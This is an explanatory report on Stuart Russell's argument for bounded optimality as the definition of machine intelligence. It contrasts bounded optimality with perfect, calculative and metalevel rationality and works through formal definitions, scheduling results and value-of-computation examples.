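# Stuart Russell's "Rationality and Intelligence: A Brief Update" and the case for bounded optimality

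## What is the chapter about, and why does it reject the older definitions of rationality?

"Rationality and Intelligence: A Brief Update" is a 2016 book chapter by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. People who want to build intelligent machines need a definition of intelligence. A leading candidate, familiar from economics and philosophy, is rationality, which means doing whatever best serves one's aims, given what one knows. Russell regards this as unusable as a target, because working out what best serves one's aims takes computation, and no real machine has unlimited time or memory. He would replace it with *bounded optimality*, which a machine has when it runs the best program it can run.

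In the abstract, Russell asks for a notion of intelligence precise enough to support a growing body of robust systems and general results. He presents bounded optimality as the end of a "sequence of conceptual shifts" and as closer than earlier definitions to what people informally mean by intelligence.

The first version of the chapter appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1997 and drew on Russell's work with Eric Wefald and Devika Subramanian. It appeared again in Renée Elio's collection *Common Sense, Reasoning, and Rationality* (Oxford University Press), which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to 2003. The updated version opens the first part of Müller's *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a volume of papers from the second conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, held in Oxford. This report reconstructs the detailed argument below from the earlier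 work, chiefly Russell and Subramanian's 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which defines the relevant concepts exactly.

Russell and Subramanian begin with how researchers use a definition of rationality. Researchers pick a property, P, and try to design systems that provably have it. This approach makes sense only if real systems can have P and people care about P. The older definitions of rationality each fail one of these conditions, and bounded optimality is designed to address those failures.

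### Agents, programs and a chess clock

Take a chess program that plays tournament games against grandmasters. Each side has a limited amount of thinking time, and a player whose time runs out loses, however good the position on the board. (On mechanical clocks a small flag drops at that moment.)

An *agent* is any physical thing we choose to describe by what it perceives and does. A *percept* is what reaches the agent at one instant. For the chess program, this could be the opponent's move, the reading on the clock or the fall of the flag. The *agent function* maps everything the agent has perceived so far to what it does next. It has a value for every time step, and for the chess program most values are "do nothing yet" because the program is still thinking. A programmer specifies this function only indirectly, by writing the *agent program*, which runs on a particular *machine*. In each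 time step, the machine executes a finite number of instructions, updates its memory and outputs an action, which is often to do nothing.

Most of the argument depends on the distinction between function and program. Suppose two programs would choose the same move in every position, but one takes a second and the other takes an hour. They have different agent functions, because the slow one is still doing nothing after the fast one has moved. Running the slow program on a faster machine would also change its agent function. For any given machine, there are agent functions that no program can produce. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function *feasible* on a machine if some program can produce it there, which means giving the right output at the right time. They distinguish this from computability, which requires only that some program eventually reach the right output.

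The last piece is the *utility function*, a numerical score for how a whole course of events turns out. In the example it is tournament points: one for a win, a half for a draw, nothing for a loss, including a loss on time. The clock matters to the program only through this score. The utility function belongs to whoever sets the problem, and a program can do well by it without containing any representation of it. An environment together with a utility function makes up a *task environment*. The value of an agent function $f$ is the score of the history that it brings about, averaged over the environments $E$ that the agent may face (here, the various opponents), with each one weighted by its probability:

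$$V(f,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(\mathrm{effects}(f,E))$$

### Perfect rationality

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant so as to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. Frank Ramsey, and after him John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gave this old idea its mathematical form, and economists used it to prove theorems about markets. It does not require omniscience, because the agent forms its expectations from its own beliefs. In the notation above, a perfectly rational agent has the agent function

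$$f_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_f V(f,\mathbf{E})$$

where the maximum ranges over every agent function there is. That range is what makes the definition useful as an upper bound. Since it leaves nothing out, no program on any machine can have a higher expected score.

The formula for $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is also a problem because it leaves out the machine. Suppose a programmer follows the definition literally and writes a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game before it moves. Given enough time, the program would pick the game-theoretically right move in each position, the one that is best against the strongest replies. But it would lose every game on time because the search would not finish, so its agent function is nothing like $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on a standard personal computer can play as $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$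 does. They state this without proof, and the corresponding claim would be false for a small enough game, because a machine can store all of noughts and crosses in a table and answer at once. This is why they limit their claim that perfectly rational agents do not exist to *non-trivial* environments.

Russell (2017) makes the same point in *Defining Intelligence*, a piece for the website Edge. A chessboard is a tiny, fully visible slice of the world with known rules, and we cannot maximise utility even there. He calls starting from perfect rationality as the objective for AI "just a nonstarter".

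The same difficulty arises outside games. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Eric Horvitz, 1987) is concerned with medical diagnosis, where a computer represents diseases and symptoms as a network of probabilities. When the network has more than one path between the same two nodes, exact inference is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP. Russell's objection does not depend on the answer, because even a fast method would take some time, and the definition of $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ does not account for computation time.

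The statistician Leonard Savage had found the same gap through his work on probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows logically from things the person already knows, so the theory requires them to compute it and act on its true value, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could include the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

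Even if one grants all of this, perfect rationality can still serve as a standard for judging answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates from advice on how to reach them. Peano's axioms settle what counts as correct arithmetic, but they don't help in teaching children to add. The best chess move is likewise the best whether or not anyone can find it in time. Russell therefore seems to go too far when he says that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, since there is no answer to the question of what to do when one cannot calculate what to do. A player who goes over a lost game and finds the winning move has learnt something true about what would have been better. The narrower conclusion that matters to an engineer still holds, which is that nobody can use $f_{\mathrm{opt}}$ as the specification of a machine to be built. The criticism doesn't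 rule out expected utility, which Russell goes on using to compare programs.

### Calculative rationality

An agent is *calculatively rational* if its deliberation eventually produces the choice that a perfectly rational agent would have made when the deliberation started. The chess program that searches to the end of the game has this property. Russell and Subramanian note that programs that evaluate influence diagrams (networks of uncertain facts, choices and payoffs) have it too. Planners that look for steps guaranteed to reach a goal also have it if rationality is understood in purely logical terms.

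This was the working standard of AI for decades because it is attainable and one can prove that a program meets it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that researchers should learn to solve a problem in principle before trying to solve it in practice, and Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right about the early stages. The usual method was to design a program that would be correct given unlimited time, then add shortcuts and approximations until it ran fast enough.

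The definition is flawed because it sets no limit on the delay. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that meets the definition because it always finds the right move, even though it could overrun the time available by a factor of $10^{50}$. If the clock allows three minutes for the move, the program needs something like $10^{34}$ times the present age of the universe. Yet it satisfies the definition as well as a program that answers in time. An essay on Edge points out that a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

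Adding shortcuts afterwards does not fix the standard, because a program whose search is cut short is no longer calculatively rational, and the definition provides no way to tell a good cut from a bad one. System-builders then rely on trial and error, which is the gap between theory and practice that Russell and Subramanian complain of. They also suspect that programs written to be correct in the limit may be poor starting points for programs that must make good decisions in limited time, but they call this belief unproven. Chess is at least consistent with it, since the programs that now beat every grandmaster do not win by searching to the end of the game.

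In 1987, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested another solution, restricting the environment until calculative and perfect rationality coincide. In effect, the machine gets only problems it can finish in time. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued against this in 1991. The restriction would allow noughts and crosses but exclude chess and most of the tasks people want machines to do.

### Metalevel rationality

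Neither definition accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, proposed one that does. In a letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (Good, 1971), he defined "Type II rationality" as the recommendation to maximise expected utility "allowing for the cost of theorizing". Type I is perfect rationality, which makes no such allowance. The idea was not new to him. A reader's notes on his collected papers, What I Just Read's *Good Thinking* (2025), record some of the consequences he drew from it, including that a quick random decision can be better than none in an emergency, and that the time to decide depends on the urgency and on how fast information is coming in. His example of the latter was "chess timed by a clock".

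Russell and Subramanian call this *metalevel rationality*. They divide the agent into an object level, which does computations about the problem, and a metalevel, which controls what the object level computes and when it stops. In the chess program, each object-level computation expands a node, which means looking one move further along a line of play. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of computations and action, where the computations must produce the action.

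Horvitz shows what an agent can gain from this with the example of an automated system in an intensive-care unit. The system must estimate the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has some condition, in order to decide on a costly treatment. One strategy, a random simulation, becomes steadily more precise. Another uses a simplified model, and is better early on and worse later. A physician has told the system in advance how quickly an answer loses value in this kind of case. When the answer's value is multiplied by that discount, the result rises, peaks and then falls as the system keeps computing. Past the peak, the answer becomes more precise but does the patient less good. With moderate urgency, the simulation has the higher peak. If the patient starts to show signs of poor oxygenation, the discount steepens and the simplified model does better. If blood pressure suddenly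 collapses, a stored rule that needs hardly any computation may do better than both. Horvitz drew these curves by hand as illustrations, not from measurements, but the reasoning is sound, and neither of the earlier definitions accounts for it.

Metalevel rationality fails as a general standard because the metalevel also has to compute. Suppose the chess program has time to expand a thousand nodes before it must move. The ideal choice is the set of expansions that leads to the best move, among all the sets that finish in time. To identify it, the metalevel would have to know what every candidate set would reveal, which is more than the search itself would reveal. Russell and Subramanian therefore judge that the metalevel problem is often harder than the object-level one. A note in Russell's chapter mentions exceptions, studied by Horvitz and John Breese in 1990, where the object level is so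 restricted that a machine can solve the metalevel problem in constant time.

A designer could add another level to limit the metalevel's effort, but that level would have its own costs and would need another above it. Horvitz noted in a 1987 footnote that this leads to an infinite regress unless experience or a rule of thumb sets limits on metalevel effort. This may be close to the paradox that Savage suspected. In practice people do set such limits, and simple policies for when to stop looking ahead have served chess programs well, but type II rationality gives no grounds for them. Suppose a rule for allocating search takes little computation and does well over thousands of positions, but wastes effort in the current one. A better sequence of computations exists for this decision, so an agent that must optimise each decision separately cannot justify following the rule. The rule can be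 justified only over the whole run of decisions that the agent will face. Russell and Subramanian make this their main reason for moving from deliberations to programs.

It is less clear that this counts against Good himself. Russell and Subramanian admit that he may have been thinking of designing an agent that limits its use of time and computation in general, which would put him closer to their own position. They read him otherwise because his discussions always seem to concern the right deliberation for a particular decision.

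### Simon, Horvitz and the step to programs

The best-known name for these complaints is Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality*. Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, wanted to replace the "global rationality" of economic theory with behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he too used chess as an example, pointing out that a full game-theoretic analysis would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. His remedy was *satisficing*, which means looking through the options until one reaches a preset "aspiration level" and then taking it. A satisficing chess program would play the first move whose estimated score passed some threshold.

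Russell and Subramanian accept that this describes many real people and organisations, but object that it never became a general account of how a limited agent *ought* to work. For some problems one could calculate the best threshold, but the rest of the design stayed fixed, so one could not ask whether a different kind of program would do better. Russell has a similar reply to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments showed that people depart from classical rationality. The goal of AI is not to copy humans, so findings about humans don't settle what that goal should be.

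Satisficing is compatible with bounded optimality, though, because it is a way to reach decisions, while bounded optimality is a test for judging programs from outside. A program can pass that test without doing any optimising of its own, and for some machines and task environments the best program may well be one that satisfices.

The phrase "bounded optimality" was in print before Russell adopted it, and Russell and Subramanian credit Horvitz with using it in 1987. In the intensive-care paper, Horvitz lists it among the desirable properties of a reasoning system with limited resources. Given a problem and the available resources, the system selects whichever of its inference strategies, or sequence of them, has the greatest expected value after accounting for the resources that inference uses. As worded, this definition has the system choose separately for each problem, which makes it close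 to metalevel rationality. On his website, in a page titled *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz describes the goal more broadly, as the best expected utility over a sequence of challenges, possibly an agent's lifetime, within the constraints of its hardware. He traces that broader goal to the same 1987 paper and contrasts it with the heuristic approaches of Simon and James March. As described there, his goal differs little from Russell's.

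Russell's own version, published with Wefald in 1991, optimises the program, subject to the limits of the machine. Designers control the program, and it produces both actions and computations. Russell and Subramanian compare the change with one in moral philosophy, where some utilitarians moved from assessing individual acts to assessing general policies for acting. Those utilitarians were mostly responding to the conflict between individual and social interests, and gave little thought to the effort of calculation. Daniel Dennett came closer to Russell's approach in his "Moral First Aid Manual", which treats finding a good decision procedure as a problem in itself. He used the example of PhD admissions in a philosophy department and concluded, as Russell and Subramanian do, that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

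## What is bounded optimality, and can such an agent be built?

Bounded optimality keeps the expected-utility score from the definition of perfect rationality, but it compares only the programs that a given machine can run. Write $M$ for the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ for the set of programs it can run, and $l$ for one of those programs. Running $l$ on $M$ produces an agent function, $\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)$, and the value of the program is the value of that function:

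$$V(l,M,\mathbf{E})=\sum_{E\in\mathbf{E}} p(E)\,U(\mathrm{effects}(\mathrm{Agent}(l,M),E))$$

In the same notation, the feasible agent functions are

$$\mathrm{Feasible}(M)=\{f \mid \exists\, l\in\mathcal{L}_M,\ f=\mathrm{Agent}(l,M)\}$$

Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\operatorname{argmax}_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

This is the maximum over $\mathrm{Feasible}(M)$, whereas perfect rationality takes the maximum over every agent function. The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for thinking time because $V$ already reflects the effects of delay. For example, a chess program has a lower $V$ if it loses games by running out of time.

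A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess computer with 8 megabytes of program memory, or $2^{26}$ bits. It can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but because the number of programs is finite, at least one does as well as any other under tournament conditions. If several tie for best, each is bounded-optimal. The older definitions don't guarantee that a solution exists. The argument proves only that a best program exists, however, and Russell and Subramanian don't identify one for chess.

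Limits on the machine can also change what counts as good behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. When unbounded players play a fixed number of rounds, defection is the only equilibrium strategy. Neyman stated in 1985, and Papadimitriou and Yannakakis later proved, that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states) and the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian count this as a bounded-optimality result in which the limit is on memory instead of speed.

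### Building one for a simple machine

In his Edge piece, Russell says progress is possible because researchers can start with very restricted machines and environments. The 1995 paper does this. Its environments are *episodic*, meaning that the agent faces a series of problems, each ending when the agent acts, and its choice in one doesn't affect the next. The machine has a stock of ready-made decision procedures. Each is a black box with a running time $t$ and a quality $q$, which is the expected reward from the action it recommends. An agent program is a fixed sequence of these procedures. The machine runs them in order on the same input and, when time is up, takes the action recommended by the best procedure that has finished.

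The best sequence depends on how delay affects the score. Russell and Subramanian prove that a single procedure is enough when there is a fixed deadline. The designer picks the one with the highest quality $q$ among those that finish in time. A single procedure is also enough when each second lowers the score by a fixed amount $c$, as when one keeps a taxi waiting. The designer then picks the procedure with the largest $q-ct$, where $t$ is its running time.

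In an example made up for this report, procedure A has quality 0.5 and takes 2 seconds, while procedure B has quality 0.8 and takes 5. A is the better program if the deadline is 4 seconds, and B is better if it is 6. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the score by 0.05, B scores higher, 0.55 to 0.40. If the penalty is more than 0.10 a second, A scores higher.

Sequences become useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds, and a signal announces it, so the agent can immediately act on its best answer so far. A alone finishes before the deadline with probability 0.8, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. B alone finishes in time with probability 0.5, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the machine runs A and then B, it finishes both at 7 seconds. The deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds with probability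 0.5, in which case the agent uses A's answer. It falls after 7 seconds with probability 0.3, in which case the agent uses B's. The sequence is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.49. The opposite order is worth only 0.40, because the agent already has B's better answer by the time A finishes.

Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal sequence always runs from lower to higher quality and from shorter to longer procedures. For a sequence in this order, one can write the value as

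$$V(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}(q_i-q_{i-1})\,[1-P_d(T_i)]$$

where $T_i$ is the time at which procedure $i$ finishes, $P_d(T_i)$ is the probability that the deadline has come by then, and $q_0=0$. Each procedure adds its improvement over the previous one, multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time. In the example, that is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, which is again 0.49.

Because the value is a sum of this kind, a designer can find the best sequence by extending shorter ones one procedure at a time. The algorithm fills in a table with the value of the best sequence that ends with a given procedure at a given time. With $n$ procedures whose running times add up to $L$, the computation grows as $n^2L$. For uniform and exponential deadline distributions, there are faster methods whose running time doesn't depend on $L$. The paper leaves aside deadlines that arrive without a signal, where the agent is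 "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff". Its example is a researcher who could publish now or improve the work and risk being scooped.

Russell and Subramanian tested the method on a simulated mail sorter, a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. A real sorter of the time used a single neural network on a chip. The simulation had 40 candidate networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. A network that ran for $t$ seconds had an assumed accuracy of $1-e^{-0.9t}$, so a one-second network would read 59% of postcodes correctly and a five-second network 99%. Another procedure took no time and sent the letter to a reject bin. The score combined sorting accuracy, the share of letters rejected and speed.

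The optimal sequence and the best single network both scored highest at about six letters a minute, where the sequence was about 7% better on the same hardware. Most of this gain came from rejecting fewer letters, because a quick network had already produced an answer if the next letter came early. In another test, when Russell and Subramanian made the arrivals less regular but kept the average interval at 20 seconds, the sequence's performance hardly changed and its lead over the best single network grew. The 7% figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve, so a real sorting office might have gained more or less. Still, the result shows that a provably optimal design can beat a sensible one without extra computing power.

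### The choice of machine

An obvious objection is that the best program for one machine may not be the best for another. With a fixed deadline of 4 seconds, procedure A is optimal on one machine because procedure B takes too long. On a machine 25% faster, B finishes in exactly 4 seconds and becomes optimal. It is hard to build a general theory on results that small changes in hardware can overturn.

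Russell and Subramanian reply with a weaker standard, borrowed from the theory of algorithms. Computer scientists regard it as a real advance when a sorting method's running time grows as $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of items. They don't give the same weight to a trick that saves a constant factor. *Asymptotic bounded optimality* (ABO) allows similar slack. Let $V^*(l,M,n,\mathbf{E})$ be the lowest value that program $l$ gets in any environment of complexity $n$, and let $kM$ be the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster or given $k$ times more memory. The program is ABO in the worst case if

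$$\exists k,n_0\ \forall l',n:\quad n>n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l,kM,n,\mathbf{E})\ge V^*(l',M,n,\mathbf{E})$$

In words, there is a single factor $k$ such that the program, on a machine improved by that factor, does at least as well as any rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. An average-case version uses expected value instead of the minimum. The definition improves the machine rather than giving the program $k$ times longer, because giving more time would not make sense for programs that determine their own running time.

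Classically optimal algorithms are a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality. An algorithm is optimal in the classical sense if, on large inputs, its worst-case running time is at most a constant multiple of any rival's. Suppose the utility function gives nothing for a wrong answer and more for a correct answer the sooner it arrives. A program then matches a rival's score exactly when it is correct and at least as fast. Making the machine $k$ times faster divides the running time by $k$, so the same programs satisfy both definitions.

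Because the average-case definition allows any constant $k$, the calculatively rational chess program that takes $10^{50}$ times too long meets it with $k$ at about $10^{50}$, although bounded optimality was supposed to exclude that program. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an ABO program "unless $k$ were enormous", and this qualification is needed to rule it out. A proof that a program is ABO is useful to an engineer only if it comes with a reasonable value of $k$.

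A program designed for one pattern of deadlines may do badly under another, so Russell and Subramanian look for a *universal* program that is asymptotically bounded optimal (ABO) under all of them. They adapt a scheduling method that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein published in 1991. The machine runs the best program for a deadline of 1 time unit, then starts again with the best program for 2 units, then 4, then 8 and so on. When the real deadline comes, the agent uses the best answer completed so far.

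This needs a machine about four times faster. The worst time for the deadline is just before a run finishes. If it comes just before 15 units have passed, the machine has completed the runs of 1, 2 and 4 units, and the work on the run of 8 is wasted. The agent has an answer worth 4 units of computation, while a program designed for this deadline could have used nearly 15. With longer runs the ratio gets closer to four but never exceeds it. (If the component programs are only ABO, the four is multiplied by their own factors.) The speedup needed is often smaller. In the example with A and B, the universal program runs A, then A again, then B, and a machine about 1.3 times faster is enough to match the optimal sequence at every moment.

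Nobody can improve on four with a single processor and no information about the deadline, according to a 1999 proof cited by Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*. Under very mild assumptions, only schedules that double the run length each time achieve it, as *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes. For $m$ processors working in parallel, Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best possible factor is

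$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}$$

This is about 2.6 for two processors and 2.1 for three, and it approaches one as $m$ grows, although the additional processors use more hardware.

The universal program also has to stop at the right time. If a signal announces the deadline, it stops then. If each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the designer has to set the quality at which the program stops. Russell and Subramanian call this an "aspiration level", a term from Simon. Stopping at that level is a form of satisficing, used here within a design that is provably ABO. Designers can also combine such programs into larger systems. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that, if the components form a tree with a limited number of branches at each node, the work of dividing a known total time among them grows only linearly with the size of the system.

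### The choice of environments

ABO does not settle which environments the designer should plan for. Das (2006), in *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems*, accepts bounded optimality as the right goal but says it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect, or what follows if the designer's beliefs about them are completely wrong. The best chess program against a certain group of grandmasters may exploit their habits and do worse against other opponents. The choice of problems also affects how we judge an agent with many tasks. Das points out that an agent that holds conversations, orders food and buys plane tickets has to divide its resources among these tasks. The best program for the whole set may not be the best for any one task.

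The worst-case version of ABO doesn't require the designer to assign probabilities, because it uses only the lowest score at each level of complexity. The designer still has to choose the class of environments and a measure of their complexity, and a program that guards against the worst case may do less well in ordinary cases.

A designer could instead set the probabilities by a general rule. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, allows for every computable environment. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that AIXI gives an environment program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler environments count for more. But the length of a program depends on the reference computer, which someone has to choose. AIXI also ignores the agent's own computation. A designer could use AIXI's weights in the definition of $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$, but they might have little to do with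 the problems that a mail sorter or a trading program will face.

Das recommends the more practical approach of evaluating agents on problems as close as possible to those they would face in the real world. This seems right, though it makes the choice of $\mathbf{E}$ partly an empirical matter, so the value of a proof of bounded optimality depends on how accurately it describes the environments. The same difficulty affects perfect rationality and any other standard based on expected performance.

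### The cost of finding the program

The most serious practical objection is that the best program may be impossible to find. No one can try all $2^{2^{26}}$ programs for the chess computer. Finding the best program can be hard even for the simple machine with its stock of procedures. Russell and Subramanian report John Binder's result that if the deadline distribution can take any form and an algorithm can only look up its values one at a time, any algorithm that finds the best sequence needs an exponential number of look-ups in the worst case. Das concludes that bounded optimality has "shifted the burden of rationality to the designer".

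He thinks this is still an improvement, because it makes more sense for the designer to solve one large optimisation problem than for the agent to solve a new one at every decision. The designer can spend months on the problem before the agent faces any deadline. The definition of $V$ does not count that effort, so the infinite regress of metalevel rationality doesn't return inside the agent. Even when nobody knows the optimum, we can use the score to rank any two programs whose performance we can measure or estimate. Das would therefore use the best program known so far, and his test is whether we would let it act for us, for example by managing our finances.

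This is reasonable engineering, but it gives up the proofs that Russell and Subramanian wanted. For complex systems, designers will usually compare a program with known alternatives without proving that no better one exists.

Learning can take over some of the designer's work. In the 1995 paper, a learning algorithm outside the agent studies past episodes and produces one procedure for each possible running time, with an estimate of its quality. Suppose that each procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one for its running time, and that each estimate is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth. The program $l$ built from them then satisfies

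$$V(l_{\mathrm{opt}},M,\mathbf{E})-V(l,M,\mathbf{E})\le \epsilon+2\epsilon_q$$

The estimation error counts twice because the method may overestimate the sequence it picks and underestimate a better one. With $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\epsilon_q=0.01$, the loss is at most 0.04. The result holds with high probability, given enough training episodes, but only for kinds of procedure that an algorithm can learn to this accuracy. It also takes the running times and the deadline distribution as given.

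An agent that learns while it works is harder to analyse, because its mistakes and the time it spends learning reduce its score. Das imagines an agent called Mary who must predict a yes-or-no outcome 100 times, scoring one point for each correct prediction and seeing the right answer after each one. In principle she should update her probabilities by Bayes's rule every time, but this takes too much computation. Several learning methods need less computation, but none is clearly best across domains. When the agent's actions also affect what it learns, optimal methods are known only for special cases. One is the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payoffs. Gittins and Jones solved it in 1974, assuming that the payoff distributions never change and that the value of future rewards declines at a constant rate.

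Russell and Subramanian leave open the case of agents that include a learning component. If the agent's program is too small for everything it might need, they expect there may be no stable best configuration. The agent would have to adapt to a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as its current program became obsolete. The definition of $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$ arguably still applies, since one can treat the rewriting as part of what the initial program does, and some initial program has the highest expected score. But the theorems about sequences assume a fixed stock of procedures. The learning theorem also assumes that new episodes come from the same distribution, which may not be true when the agent's learning changes the problems it meets.

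## What did the 2016 update add, and what has happened since?

In the abstract of the 2016 chapter, Russell mentions "some promising recent developments", and the reference list gives a good idea of what they are. Seventeen of the listed works date from 1998 or later, after the 1997 paper was published. Most of these deal with Monte Carlo tree search, the theory of choosing computations, hierarchical reinforcement learning and planning, or probabilistic programming. In the acknowledgements, Russell credits more recent results to work with Nick Hay, one of his doctoral students at Berkeley.

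Monte Carlo tree search picks a move in a game by playing out many partly random games from the current position and comparing the results. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, an algorithm that directs most of these simulations to moves that have done well so far, while still trying the others occasionally. A program can stop after any number of simulations and play the move that looks best, which suits games with time limits. Hay's work with Russell is about the remaining problem of deciding which simulations are worth running.

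Hierarchical methods reduce how far ahead an agent has to think in detail. Someone planning a trip decides to fly before working out how to get to the airport, and never plans individual footsteps. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) let programs choose among extended courses of action. In Ronald Parr and Russell's (1998) method, a programmer writes an incomplete program and a learning algorithm finds the best way to fill in the choices left open. This resembles a small-scale search for $l_{\mathrm{opt}}$, since it looks for the best program in a restricted set, but the score usually leaves out computing time. For planning, Bhaskara Marthi, Russell and Jason Wolfe (2008) described each high-level step by the situations it could lead to, so that a planner can establish that an outline will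 work before filling in the details.

Probabilistic programming languages, such as BLOG (2005) and Church (2008), let a programmer write a model of an uncertain world as a short program. A general-purpose algorithm then computes the probabilities. BLOG can handle an unknown number of objects, for example when a radar operator doesn't know how many aircraft produced a set of blips. These languages make it easier to state what an agent should believe, but inference can still take too long, so they don't solve the problem of limited computation.

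Two of the smaller additions are closer to bounded optimality itself. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs, and showed that cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger (2006) showed that when computing capacity is limited, the best possible brain may consist of parts with conflicting goals, though an observer might mistake the conflict for a defect.

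### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald's work on metareasoning, which dates from before the 1997 paper, treats a computation as something an agent can buy. Its price is time or energy, and its benefit is a better choice of action. Suppose an agent has beliefs $b$, and a computation $c$ would change them to $b'$. The *value of computation* is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b']\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

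The first term is how well the agent expects to do if it computes before acting, and the second is how well it expects to do if it acts now. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) trace the idea to 1968 in *Selecting Computations*. James Matheson took it from the theory of the value of information, and Good independently proposed it as a way to control search in chess.

Suppose option A is worth exactly 0.5, and option B is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. Without further thought, the agent expects 0.5 from either. Now suppose a computation would reveal exactly what B is worth. Half the time B is worse than A, so the agent takes A and gets 0.5. Otherwise it takes B, which is then worth 0.75 on average. The expected result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, so the computation is worth doing if the time and resources it uses are worth less than 0.125. If A were worth 0.9, the same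 computation would add only 0.005, because it would seldom change the choice.

The second illustration shows how an agent can go wrong by valuing computations one at a time. Option A is worth 0.8, and option B is worth the average of two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. B's expected value is 0.5, so the agent initially prefers A. Looking at one bit changes B's expected value to 0.25 or 0.75. Both are below 0.8, so the agent still takes A and gains nothing from looking. But there is a one in four chance that both bits are 1, which would make B worth 1, or 0.2 more than A. Being able to see both bits is therefore worth 0.05, before subtracting any utility lost by checking. An agent that checks the second bit only when the first is 1 makes 1.5 checks on average, so checking is worthwhile if each check reduces utility by less than about 0.033.

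An agent that considers only whether the next computation alone would be worthwhile never looks at the first bit. Russell and Wefald used this one-step rule as an approximation, and Hay and colleagues call it the *myopic policy*. They prove that the myopic policy computes only when the best policy would too, so it can stop too early but never too late.

### Which simulations to run

UCT's rule for choosing simulations comes from work on bandit problems, such as the slot-machine problem that Gittins and Jones solved. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model. A gambler who tries a bad machine loses money, and so has reason to avoid machines that look bad. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and only the move finally played affects the result. A bandit rule therefore simulates moves with low current estimates too rarely. It also doesn't specify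 when to stop, because the theory assumes that the gambler plays for ever. A better model is the *selection problem* from statistics, in which one uses resources to gather evidence about several options and then chooses one of them.

Hay and colleagues write this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The state is the list of results so far. At each step the program either runs another simulation, at cost $c$, or stops and takes the option with the highest expected utility. If it stops after $N$ simulations, in state $S_N$, its expected score is

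$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-cN+\max_i \mu_i(S_N)\Big]$$

where $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the expected utility of option $i$ given the results. On average, the best policy runs no more simulations than the value of perfect information divided by $c$. If knowing everything would improve the choice by 0.125 and each simulation costs 0.001, that is at most 125.

This limits only the average. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. After one success and one failure the odds are even again, and if each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue. Long runs like this become very unlikely, but the best policy has no fixed number of simulations after which it always stops. An agent can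 therefore use more computation on a decision than the decision was worth without having made a mistake.

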